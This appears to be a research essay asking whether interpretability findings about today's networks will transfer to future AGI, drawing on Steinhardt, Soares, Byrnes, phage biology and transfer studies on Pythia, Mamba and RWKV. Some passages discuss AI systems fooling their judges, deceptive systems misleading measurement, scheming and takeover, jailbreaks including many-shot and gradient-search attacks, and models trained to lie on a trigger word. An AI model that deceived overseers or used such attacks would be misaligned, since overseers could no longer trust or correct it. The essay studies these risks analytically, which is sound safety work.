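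Nuclear theory was mature by 1954, but it still had a gap that outstanding physicists missed. That year, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected one form of lithium in it to stay inert, but the lithium reacted, and the explosion was nearly three times as powerful as planned.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, similarly argues that AI needs a science of how training shapes a network, just as engineers needed a science of steam before they could prevent steam engine disasters. The comparison also supports the other side, because much of thermodynamics came from trying to understand engines that already ran. If a science of AI develops in the same way, people will get it by tinkering with present models.

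A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* was less hopeful. He saw no difference between the search for ways to control AGI and medieval attempts at perpetual motion, which continued until physics showed that no such machine can exist. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that nobody can describe the uses of a breakthrough beforehand. He argued that people could not have listed the applications of electricity before they knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. The essayist answered, correctly, that this reasoning would justify any research. Ngo's examples show that early work can prove useful, but not that this particular work will.

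One result does favour tinkering. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it formed an internal picture of the board, which it used to predict the next move. Participants in the same discussion pointed out that most existing theories of deep learning would not have predicted this. Theory has not caught up since. A 2026 comment on *quick paper review* describes it as impressive but still hard to connect to the most advanced language models.

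If the missing-theory argument is right, findings will carry over badly to new systems until someone discovers the right theory, and very well afterwards. How well they carry over would depend less on how different the new systems are than on whether that theory has been found. The argument therefore doesn't support strong decay, or quite the same break that Ruthenis has in mind.

### Change that comes in jumps

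Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that AI systems change in kind as they grow, and that people who extrapolate from past trends will keep being surprised. He borrows the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that "more is different." Uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only when the lump is large enough.

His examples from AI show several kinds of jump. In 1981 a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 2021 prices, and by 1990 it cost about $9,000. IBM could then build a translation system that learned from 2.87 million sentences, an idea proposed in 1949. Around 2015, more computing power let neural networks overtake simpler methods that had beaten them on smaller amounts of data. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that large language models could pick up a task from a few examples in the request. One standard translation score rose from 5 to 25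 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million weights. The last example, from 2021, is grokking, in which a small network learned its training examples perfectly within 1,000 steps but got almost nothing else right. After about 100,000 steps its score on new examples suddenly began to climb, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

Steinhardt dates the first of the four jumps to about 1995, so the gaps between them are roughly twenty years, five years and one year. He says anyone who trusts trends should notice that one trend is for trends to break more often. He admits that recent examples are easier to remember and that he may have picked a convenient list. AI development also sped up enormously over the period, so the jumps might be evenly spaced if the gaps were measured in dissimilarity instead of years.

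Evenly spaced jumps would be enough for strong decay. If each jump doubles the work of getting from what people already know to an understanding of the new system, three jumps multiply the work by eight and ten multiply it by about a thousand, unless starting from scratch becomes quicker first. A long series of equal jumps looks like strong decay overall, so Steinhardt's argument, which predicts repeated jumps, supports strong decay better than any argument that predicts only one jump.

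But Steinhardt's examples mostly concern what AI systems can do and which methods work best, and people's understanding of how the systems work inside might survive such changes. Some of it clearly doesn't, since most of the earlier work on translating phrase by phrase became irrelevant when neural networks took over machine translation. Grokking is less discouraging. It happens on clock arithmetic, among other tasks, and the networks that learn clock arithmetic are among the few whose algorithms researchers can largely explain. In every size of model he tested, Trott also found attention heads that attend to the previous word. Those sizes cover almost the whole range in which GPT-3's translation score jumped. Steinhardt himself argues that many findings hold across jumps.

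Understanding the internals of AI systems has so far done little to help predict jumps in their abilities. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* points out that researchers discovered grokking by testing networks, and only then looked inside to explain it. The essay also notes that the image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell, but Imagen, a rival system, could two months later. An explanation of this failure would have been out of date within two months.

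### When general ability arrives

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, expects one jump, which he calls the sharp left turn, to matter more than the others. In this jump, a system becomes able to solve problems in many new areas at once, but the properties that kept it safe don't extend to those areas. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but humans later invented birth control. Human knowledge also grew very quickly through culture, while human genes barely changed. If an AI similarly gains most of its abilities from something other than training, its developers may be unable to train away the flaws that appear with those abilities.

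He thinks interpretability tools would fail at the same moment. He considers training a second network to report what the first one knows, and compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. By the time primates appeared, the researchers would have a good account of vision. Then one species would invent language and start to reason about topology, and the scanning tools would be of little use for following its thoughts. A second network that could keep up would be so capable that people would need to worry about its honesty too.

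Soares still wants more interpretability research, but he says three conditions must hold for it to solve the main problem, and he doubts each of them. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AGI's architecture would have to allow people to direct it at a goal of their choosing, and the tools would have to give them enough understanding to do so.

His critics object most to the comparison with evolution. They say that genes set up a brain that learns, and that a person comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, not by inheriting the liking. An AI's training resembles that learning more than it resembles natural selection, and the rewards in it seem to work fairly well. Defenders answer that the comparison is only meant to show that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants the result. Neither side settles whether an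 AGI's abilities will come mainly from outside its training. Soares says that his opponents assume the problem away when they expect training to improve ability and safety together, but his own expectation is also an assumption.

In a later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he compares a future theory of AI to Newton's mechanics. It passed a vast number of tests and would still fail anyone who used it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of a theory that fails far from where people tested it, but a poor example of a sudden break. According to relativity, an object's momentum is Newton's figure multiplied by

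1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's figure is too low by about half a percent. At half the speed of light, the true momentum is 1.15 times his figure, at nine tenths it is 2.3 times, and at 99% it is about 7 times. Someone who tested the theory at increasing speeds would see it going wrong well before it became useless. If knowledge about AI fails in this way, studying intermediate systems would give people some warning.

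Soares does not expect there to be an intermediate version of the most important case, an AI that could really take over. Suppose a country tests whether Bob would abuse a dictator's powers by first making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, no test can fully reproduce the situation of an AI that could take over. Because that AI does not exist yet, this problem would remain even if every finding about the insides of AI carried over to it.

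A commenter on the essay pointed to the Wright brothers, who followed the published wisdom on flight, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own data by testing gliders. They learned to steer because they had gliders to practice with. This is a fair argument for working on real systems, but the brothers could crash a glider and try again, and Soares argues that people may not be able to recover from a failed test of an AGI.

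Soares's argument predicts a single break. An AGI after the turn would also be harder to understand in itself, partly because of the concepts it uses, so understanding it from scratch would take longer. One jump in intrinsic difficulty isn't strong decay, which would require difficulty to keep multiplying as systems went further beyond the turn. Soares gives no reason to expect a particular rate.

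### A different algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that AGI will probably not be a language model. He begins a reply to the researcher Dileep George with their shared view that the human cortex uses largely the same learning algorithm for vision, movement, language and reasoning. Both expect an AI that can run companies and do innovative science to use a similar one. George compares language models to the airships of the early 1900s, which were impressive and successful, and his own line of work to the Wright brothers' aeroplanes.

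If they are right, people might learn little about AGI from a catalogue of features and circuits in language models. Byrnes is less certain than this suggests. When a commenter pressed him, he said he expected language models to level off before they transformed the world, but added "well, who knows, I guess". He argues that even people who consider the possibility unlikely should prepare for it. In July 2026 he expanded a different part of the reply, on whether AIs will eventually found and run almost all companies, but did not change the assumption about algorithms. The mathematical proofs of that autumn count against one half of that assumption, since solving famous open problems looks a lot like innovative science.

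People disagree widely about how likely such a special algorithm is. In *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022), jylin04 questioned whether the architectures of the time would scale up to AGI. A commenter called the disagreement a matter of intuition. He said jylin04 put the chance that the brain relies on a special architecture AI researchers would fail to find by searching at about 50%, while Ajeya Cotra, the report's author, would put it at 10%. The commenter thought even 5% was generous. Contrary to Byrnes, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that future AI will be scaled-up versions of present models. On that view, lessons from present models remain relevant, and a safety method that shows no sign of working on them probably won't work later.

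Both views could turn out to be right, one after the other. The commenter who pressed Byrnes suggested that a huge language model might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes but good enough to develop a better architecture within a year or two. Knowledge about language models would then apply to that model but not to the architecture it developed, and people would have very little time to start over.

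A switch to a brain-like algorithm would be a single break, possibly smaller than it seems. Byrnes thinks neuroscience already provides enough to start making such an AI safe. He says human drives such as hunger and the wish for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and an AGI's designers would have to build in something that does the same job. He also reasons from MuZero, an existing program that learned to play games by planning ahead. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start being kind. Byrnes calls the example silly, but he expects what is true of MuZero here to hold for AGI too. The closest system to a brain-like AGI that people already understand might be MuZero or the brain, and the AGI's distance from language models would then matter much less.

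## Why think that findings carry far?

Steinhardt's list of jumps is the best support for strong decay. Yet in the overview of his 2022 essay series, *More Is Different for AI*, he thinks we can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones, even though he expects future systems to fail in ways that no existing system does. These views are compatible because a finding about how networks learn can stay true even if a trend in what AI can do breaks.

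### Three cases from machine learning

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network go wrong, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after the image classifier AlexNet arguably began modern deep learning. By 2022 developers had changed the architectures, begun to pretrain networks on large general datasets, and built models that could pick up a task from a few examples. As far as Steinhardt knew, every neural network still had the weakness, and the main partial remedy for all of them was adversarial training, which means training the network on such inputs. He bet that any full solution would rely heavily on adversarial training, and concluded that a strategy for making AI safe must either solve the problem or work despite it.

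This has held up well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem. In language models they take the form of jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that models that handle both pictures and text remain vulnerable, even when an attacker targets only the part that encodes the picture. Researchers are still trying the old remedy on such models, as in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026).

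Knowing about the weakness has not made it easier to fix. *Position* (2025) argues that the field began with simple models and clear objectives, and that its problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task for a defender to secure. New abilities also create new ways to attack a model. For example, one that can read very long prompts can be manipulated by a prompt containing hundreds of examples of harmful answers. Someone who predicted in 2013 that the weakness would last would have been right, but would still have had to work out most of the details again.

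Steinhardt's next case is the number of examples a network needs to learn a new task. From around 2016, researchers found that pretrained networks need fewer than networks that start from random weights, and that more and better pretraining data reduces the number further. This suggested that a network with enough pretraining would need only a handful, as GPT-3 later did. He bet that the pattern would hold in nearly any field until networks came close to the theoretical minimum, and that it would continue even as they gained new abilities such as long-term planning.

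Steinhardt's rule has held so far. Models in 2026 carry out long tasks and prove famous conjectures, and their developers still begin by training them to predict huge amounts of text. But the reinforcement learning that follows uses a great many attempts at each kind of problem, and the rule doesn't include an estimate of how much pretraining should reduce that number. The claim that pretraining reduces it has carried over better than any estimate of how much.

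Steinhardt's claim about unfamiliar inputs was more of a forecast. He put networks at about 8 on a scale where 0 means behaving at random in situations the training did not cover and 10 means behaving exactly as intended. This assumes that the training examples are reasonably varied and that the network is good at its original task, with something like 97% accuracy on a yes-or-no question. A network that has seen only American streets might misread a French sign, but mostly by ignoring the text or mistaking the sign for a similar American one. Because there are few such plausible mistakes, even a weak hint about the intended behaviour should correct them. He expected this to remain true as networks became more capable.

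Steinhardt's forecast is hard to score because he gave no way to measure the 8. Jailbreaks count against it, since the right prompt can still get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, attackers can bypass most existing defences if they know how those defences work. But a successful jailbreak tends to produce a fluent harmful answer rather than gibberish, which fits the idea that a network chooses among a few sensible behaviours. Steinhardt was also writing about ordinary unfamiliar situations, not ones that an attacker has searched for.

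He relied heavily on that idea. Developers train AI partly on human approval, and a system could learn to fool its judges instead of doing what they want. If those two behaviors are among only a few natural ways for a system to generalize from its training, people need little extra information to select the right one. Judging outputs won't provide that information, because they look fine either way, but he thought better interpretability tools had a good chance of providing it. He wrote that regularities like these often turn an intractable problem into "only 300,000 hours of work", which is about what four research groups would do in five years.

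All three cases concern what networks do rather than the mechanisms by which they do it. They show that some knowledge about AI has survived large changes, but not that knowledge of circuits will. The plan for detecting a system that fools its judges requires interpretability tools that work on that system, so it depends on some of the transfer that is in question.

### Bacteria and elephants

Machine learning has a short history, so Steinhardt also turned to biology. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, wanted the simplest living system he could experiment on. In 1937 he visited a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology that studied heredity in fruit flies, and found the flies too complicated. Another researcher there, Emory Ellis, was working on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis showed him curves of how they multiplied. Delbrück did not believe them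 at first, but he soon convinced himself and joined the work.

From about 1940, a network of biologists studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, formed around Max Delbrück and became known as the phage group. Most biologists at the time studied more complex organisms, and some doubted that anything as simple as a phage could teach them much. In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria showed that bacteria become resistant to a phage through mutations that arise without exposure to it, when bacteriologists commonly believed that bacteria had no genes. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that when a phage infects a bacterium, its DNA goes in and most of its protein stays outside. Many scientists had assumed that protein carried heredity. Members of the group also helped to establish how DNA copies itself, and that cells read the genetic code three letters at a time. These findings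 about mutation, heredity and the genetic code also hold for people, who have about 30 trillion cells each.

Jacques Monod's work on the control of genes followed a similar course. The bacterium *E. coli* makes an enzyme for digesting lactose only when lactose or a similar sugar is present. *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* describes how Monod's group studied this at one end of a corridor at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, while François Jacob worked at the other end with bacteria that carry a phage. The two systems seemed to have nothing in common until the researchers compared them. In 1961 they proposed that some genes exist to control others. One gene makes a repressor, a protein that binds to the DNA and keeps a set of neighbouring genes, called an operon, switched off until the sugar arrives and the repressor comes off.

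Monod said that anything true of *E. coli* must also be true of an elephant. *The unseen world* traces the idea to an earlier microbiologist, Albert Kluyver, and *The cognitive cell* calls Monod's version an overstatement. Elephants do have genes that control other genes. *Evolution of Regulated Transcription* explains that complex cells share many features of gene control with bacteria because the machinery originated in bacteria-like organisms. But *Interplay of Gene Expression Noise and Ultrasensitive Dynamics Affects Bacterial Operon Organization* notes that operons are rare in complex cells.

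The details differ even where the task is the same. *N-acetylglucosamine Signaling* compares how *E. coli* and a yeast switch on the genes for digesting one sugar. In *E. coli*, a repressor comes off the DNA, much as in Monod's case. In the yeast, a sensor protein detects the sugar and helps loosen the DNA, which complex cells keep tightly packed, so that the cell can read it. This packing is one reason *Quantitative dissection of transcription in development yields evidence for transcription-factor-driven chromatin accessibility* gives for doubting that equations that predict the activity of several bacterial operons will work in complex cells.

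Biologists also made one large mistake. They generally assumed that each gene is a single continuous stretch of DNA in every organism, as it is in bacteria and phages. In 1977 Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp independently found that a gene in higher organisms can lie in several separate pieces, which caused a sensation, as Daneholt recalled in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1993 Nobel Prize in medicine. The cell copies the whole stretch, cuts out the superfluous parts and joins up the rest. Most human genes work this way. The rule was true of the organisms that biologists had studied and seemed as basic as the genetic code, but it did not carry over to higher organisms.

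### Shared ancestors and alien biologists

Living things may be a poor comparison for AI because, unlike neural networks, they share ancestors. Steinhardt partly sympathises with this objection, but he thinks the objection makes the phage group's bet look safer than it was. He writes that findings generalise because of some mechanism, which is often obvious only in hindsight. He adds that common ancestry does not guarantee that findings transfer, since gene control works somewhat differently in bacteria and people, and some bacteria and viruses have circular genomes.

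This shows that shared ancestry is not enough for findings to carry over, but it may still be necessary, and that is the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a view on which relatedness is part of the background knowledge that justifies reasoning from a laboratory animal to other species. Unless something else can take the place of relatedness, we can learn little about AI from the phage group's success.

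A post about biological terms in AI safety, *on model organisms 1*, says that people can learn about humans from mice because the two have a common ancestor, develop in similar ways, and evolved toward the same objective. Commercial language models have rough counterparts to all three, since companies copy one another's designs and train their models in similar ways for similar purposes. Models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, which Greenblatt recommended studying, are less representative. The post compares them to mice bred to get cancer. Those mice are typically young and otherwise healthy, and their tumours are often a poor guide to cancer in old people.

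Biology is also a favourable comparison. Steinhardt considered economics, where findings are notoriously hard to carry from one setting to another. He expects findings to carry better in machine learning because researchers can quickly run controlled experiments on networks, which economists often can't do on economies. He proposed testing whether the science of machine learning would find important regularities within five years (by 2027), and whether they would survive repeated jumps.

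A commenter on Steinhardt's argument raised a harder objection. The phage group wanted to find mechanisms that bacteria share with people, and biologists already knew a lot about people. The commenter contrasted this with an alien that has a very different biology and studies *E. coli* to learn about the general intelligences on Earth, which it has never met. The alien might conclude that these intelligences reproduce by dividing in two and perceive the world mainly through chemicals. The commenter thought AI researchers were closer to the alien's position than to the phage group's.

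The history of biology supports this. Gregor Mendel inferred genes from pea plants long before anyone showed that bacteria have them. *Controlling systems and controlling legacies* reports that Barbara McClintock, who worked on maize, had proposed by 1951 that controlling elements might explain why cells with the same hereditary material develop differently, ten years before Jacob and Monod's paper on the operon. Biologists believed until 1977 that genes were continuous, even though they could check what they learned from bacteria against complex organisms. An alien with only bacteria could not have found the mistake.

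Steinhardt's point about mechanisms answers only part of this. The alien could ask what causes each thing it observes. *E. coli* reproduces by dividing because it is a single cell, so the alien should not expect an animal with trillions of cells to reproduce that way. Copying DNA does not depend on being a single cell, so the alien could reasonably expect animals to do it too. But nothing in a bacterium would suggest that people talk or make plans, which is what the alien would most need to know.

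AI researchers have an advantage over the alien because they already know one kind of general intelligence, people. In *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, jylin04 takes machine-learning systems and people as the two best stand-ins for AGI and looks for what they have in common. Most obviously, both acquire most of their abilities by learning, which adjusts many internal quantities. A finding that depends only on this shared feature has a good chance of applying to AGI. Findings about goals are less likely to carry over, because present networks and people seem to differ in how they get their goals. The best models of 2026 are also far closer to AGI than a bacterium is to a person. But researchers still face the alien's problem with any trait that appears only in systems more advanced than today's, and scheming of the kind Ruthenis fears could be such a trait.

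### A finding travels as far as its cause

Steinhardt's remark about mechanisms suggests that a finding should hold wherever its cause is present. If networks have some property because of how people train them, every network trained that way should have it, though others may not.

Detailed findings usually depend on more causes than general ones. Suppose that each step of dissimilarity has a chance q of removing any given cause, independently of the others. A finding that needs n causes then survives d steps with probability

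(1 − q)ⁿᵈ

Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 10% and d is six steps. A finding with one cause then has a 53% chance of surviving, and a finding that needs five causes has a 4% chance. People who study broad regularities could therefore see far more of their findings survive than people who study particular circuits, even across the same series of systems. Real causes are not independent, since one redesign can remove several at once, and a different cause can sometimes produce the same result. But the calculation fits the biology fairly well, since the existence of genes that control other genes carried over and the operon mostly did not.

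Gradient descent, the usual method of calculating small corrections to the weights, may be one widely shared cause. It helps explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find. An attacker who has the weights can use the same kind of calculation to find which small changes to an input, such as a picture or a prompt, would do the most damage. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* and a well-known automatic search for jailbreaks both use this kind of attack. Designers would remove this cause if they evolved networks by random variation and selection, wrote the program by hand, or found a learning rule without such calculations. Gradient descent would also matter less in an AI that gained most of its abilities after training, as Soares expects.

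Language models also learn from much the same text, which could lead models from different companies to form similar features for phrases, facts and styles of writing. This reason for similarity would weaken if developers trained AI mainly in simulated worlds or through games against itself. Talkie, a language model mentioned in *on model organisms 1*, was trained only on text from before 1930. If a feature of ordinary models also appears in Talkie, modern text isn't needed to produce it.

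The world that networks learn to predict may be the most durable of these causes. To predict pictures or text well, a network has to learn real regularities, such as edges, objects and human habits. These stay the same under a new architecture or training method, though they change with the subject, as with the models of antibodies. A far more capable system might also rely on regularities that people have never noticed, unless the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and very different minds settle on the same concepts.

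AI researchers can test what causes a finding by training a model again with one suspected cause removed and seeing whether the finding persists, much as biologists learn what a gene does by breeding an animal without it, called a knockout. *on model organisms 1* points out that with enough money and effort, AI researchers can reproduce something like a company's whole training process, whereas biologists can't create a new species. A finding that survives several such removals is a good candidate for one that will hold in AGI. The number of existing models that show it is weaker evidence, because those models have so many causes in common.

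Steinhardt concedes that measurement would fail on a deceptive system much smarter than people, because it might change its own features to mislead them. He replies that the aim is to avoid ever producing such a system.

### Present systems as a warm-up

jylin04's argument that present systems are a warm-up, which builds tools and intuition for AGI, is weaker but could hold even if no finding about them carries over. If AGI kept discovering new goals, as people do, its developers would badly want to read off what goals it had at a given moment. The alternative is to make such a system safe without looking inside it, and jylin04 thinks that problem is too vague to solve.

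Scientists often turn to an easier problem in this way. Besides the reuse of image-classifier methods on transformers, jylin04 cites theorists who were studying simple networks and found an even simpler family of algorithms that still learn their own features. This let them study feature learning separately from the effects of architecture.

The phage group's work is a clearer example, and it carried further. Phages leave visible spots, called plaques, where they kill bacteria in a layer, so researchers can count phages by counting the spots. In 1950 Renato Dulbecco, who was working with Delbrück, adapted this method to viruses that infect animals by using a sheet of animal cells in place of the bacteria. This let researchers study those viruses quantitatively, and his work on them later won him a Nobel Prize. The group's summer course, which began in 1945, also trained many of the future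 leaders of molecular biology.

jylin04 admits that the warm-up argument "may seem a bit like motivated reasoning". There are grounds for the suspicion. The essay recommends much the same research whether AGI turns out to resemble present systems or people, and that research was close to what jylin04 already planned to do. The phage group is also a success that people picked out afterwards. Less successful choices get less attention, such as the guinea pig, which scientists used to study human epilepsy as early as 1899 and which later lost out to rats and mice as the standard laboratory mammal.

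This argument may be sound even though it is convenient, but it would be more convincing with a record of which tools researchers reuse on new kinds of system and how much time they save. That record would include the move from image classifiers to transformers, though these are fairly similar because both learn by gradient descent. Intuition can also mislead researchers when systems differ more. Experience with bacteria taught biologists to expect continuous genes, and researchers who have spent years with language models may likewise bring the wrong expectations to an AGI that works differently.

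## Do findings transfer between today's kinds of model?

Researchers have looked for the same structures, and tried the same tools, in networks that differ only in their random starting weights, in networks of different sizes and architectures, and in networks trained on images and on text. Findings hold well when only the starting weights differ. Across larger differences, tools have carried over more reliably than detailed findings, though a tool can run without problems on a new network and still reveal very little about it.

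### The same design with a different start

To say that a finding holds in a second network, researchers must first decide which parts of the two networks correspond. Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so the fifth head in one network need not correspond to the fifth head in another, even if both have the same architecture and training text. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond. They can do the same job (function), appear at the same stage of training (development), sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth (position), connect to other parts in the same way (relation), or occupy the same region of the space of weights or internal activity (configuration). He thinks two circuits must share a function to count as the same, and treats the other four as extra evidence.

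His own experiment covers development and position. He gave each Pythia model ten English stories of about a thousand words, at 16 stages of its training, and measured how much each attention head looked at the previous word. For a sentence of n words, a head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to the previous word when it processes word i. A head that always looked exactly one word back would score 1.

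The growth of these heads over training was almost as similar between models of different sizes (average correlation 0.95) as between versions of the same size. A single curve based only on the amount of training accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 models. Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. The heads' position was much less consistent and mostly did not transfer between sizes. In the smallest models, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and different sizes agreed even less.

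This is about the easiest possible test of transfer, because the models share a design and a training text, and looking at the previous word helps with almost any prediction of the next one. Trott chose it for that reason, since generalization that failed here would be unlikely to work elsewhere. He also measured where heads attend rather than what they contribute to the output. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) explains why this difference matters, using the task of processing correctly nested brackets. Two-layer transformers can solve it equally well with many different attention patterns, so a researcher who examines one head alone may misjudge what the network is doing. Larger transformers have even more possible solutions.

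### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer can look back at every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A recurrent network reads in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent designs that predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three transformer interpretability tools on them.

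Researchers can try to steer a model by recording its internal activity on pairs of answers, only one of which shows some behaviour, and averaging the difference. Adding that average to the model's activity should push it toward the behaviour. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer, and for several behaviours it did almost nothing. The effects were if anything smaller than in transformers, although Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer because their state is so compact. They also developed a version that edits the state directly. With one pair of prompts, one asking for French and the other for English, they got RWKV to tell a story about a dog in French.

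The tuned lens uses a small translator for each layer of a model, trained to turn that layer's activity into a guess at the next word. The guesses improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers. An older version without trained translators did much worse in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly gave back the input word because Mamba uses the same table to read words in and to write them out.

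The third tool was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba to answer wrongly when the name Bob appeared in a question and correctly when the name was Alice. Probes trained only on easy Alice questions could still pick out the right answers to hard Bob questions, even though the model gave wrong ones. They scored above 70% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, and the results for a similar transformer followed the same pattern. This is encouraging for efforts to detect when a model's answers contradict information it holds internally. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to give false answers in response to a single word, and lying that developed without such deliberate training might appear differently in a model's internal activity.

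In all three cases, a method transferred. The reason is clear at least for the tuned lens, which requires each layer to add its result to a running total that passes through the whole network. Mamba, RWKV and modern transformers all do this. An architecture without a running total would be a harder test.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for transfer of findings. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which learned from the same collection of text. Mamba has no exact counterpart to a transformer's neurons, so they used sparse autoencoders to find comparable features. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activity as a sum

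activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed pattern for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so nearly every f is zero for any given word. In this study each autoencoder had 24,576 features, 32 times as many as there were numbers in the activity it rebuilt.

The researchers ran both models on a million words and word fragments, and for each Pythia feature found the Mamba feature that rose and fell most closely with it. The average correlation was 0.74. To see how much of the mismatch came from the architecture, they compared Pythia with another Pythia trained from different random weights, and the average was 0.76. When they compared two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia, it was 0.81. The match between Pythia and Mamba was therefore 0.26 short of perfect, but 0.19 of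 that gap was present even within a single model. Different random weights added 0.05, and the change of architecture added only 0.02. When the researchers compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

The features that matched almost perfectly were mostly simple ones, such as a feature for a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. More complex features often agreed in theme but responded most strongly to different examples, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. This matters for safety because the features people would need to tell whether a system is deceiving them would presumably be complex.

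Wang and colleagues also examined the induction circuit, which transformers use to predict text that repeats. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, "Lovelace" is a good guess for the next word. One attention head marks "Lovelace" as the word that came after "Ada", and at the second "Ada" another head finds that mark and copies the word. Trott thinks induction heads are especially promising candidates for transfer, because across transformers they match in function, development and relation, and roughly in position.

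Mamba has no attention heads, but it completes a repeated name in much the same way as a transformer. The researchers swapped in activity from an altered text along one route at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. A component that blends neighbouring words joined "Ada" to "Lovelace" and wrote the pair into the state in layer 17, and the model retrieved it at the second "Ada". The algorithm therefore transferred, except that Mamba writes the pair one word late, after "Lovelace" has passed. The researchers don't know why. Someone who assumed the transformer's timing would have altered the activity at the wrong word and seen little effect.

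### From pictures to text

The reuse of Olah's strategies on transformers was a transfer of method and skill, and several other tools came to language models in a similar way. The tuned lens draws on work from 2016 that read predictions out of the middle layers of image classifiers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea behind sparse autoencoders to 1990s research that explained cells in the visual cortex of mammals as a code in which only a few of many units are active at once.

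Findings transfer less easily from image models to language models. Nothing in a language model should correspond to a detector for black-and-white pictures. The two kinds of network might still share higher-level concepts, since people both photograph cats and write about them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made a much stronger claim, proposing that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data, and that larger and more capable networks are closer to it. A photograph of a cat and its caption both record the same cat, so a network that models either photographs or captions well has to capture something about cats. The paper also argued that few internal arrangements can serve many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

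If the hypothesis is right, findings should transfer better as AI systems become more capable, even though people expect a great rise in ability to make them transfer worse. Today's best models might then be more similar to AGI than to one another in how they represent the world.

To test this, Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image network turned each picture into a list of numbers, a language model did the same with each caption, and the researchers found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

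overlap = (number of items in both lists) / 10

averaged over all items. Better language models overlapped more with image networks, which fits the hypothesis. But the best score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain. They also named several limits. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a system built for one narrow task may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. People may also be pushing AI toward human-like concepts because those are what they want from it.

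### What the critics found

The score for two unrelated networks is often above zero, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that under many measures it rises with the networks' size. Wide networks describe each item with so many numbers that some resemblance appears by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found a threshold t that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. A raw score s then becomes

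corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.36 becomes 0.2.

After this correction, the correlation between the similarity measure CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks became more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for real shared content.

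Neighbour overlap can overstate how similar two networks are when the collection is small. With only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have few other cars near it, so two networks can agree for lack of alternatives. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the image network's nearest neighbour could be a car in the same pose, while the language model's could be a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours differed even though both were sensible.

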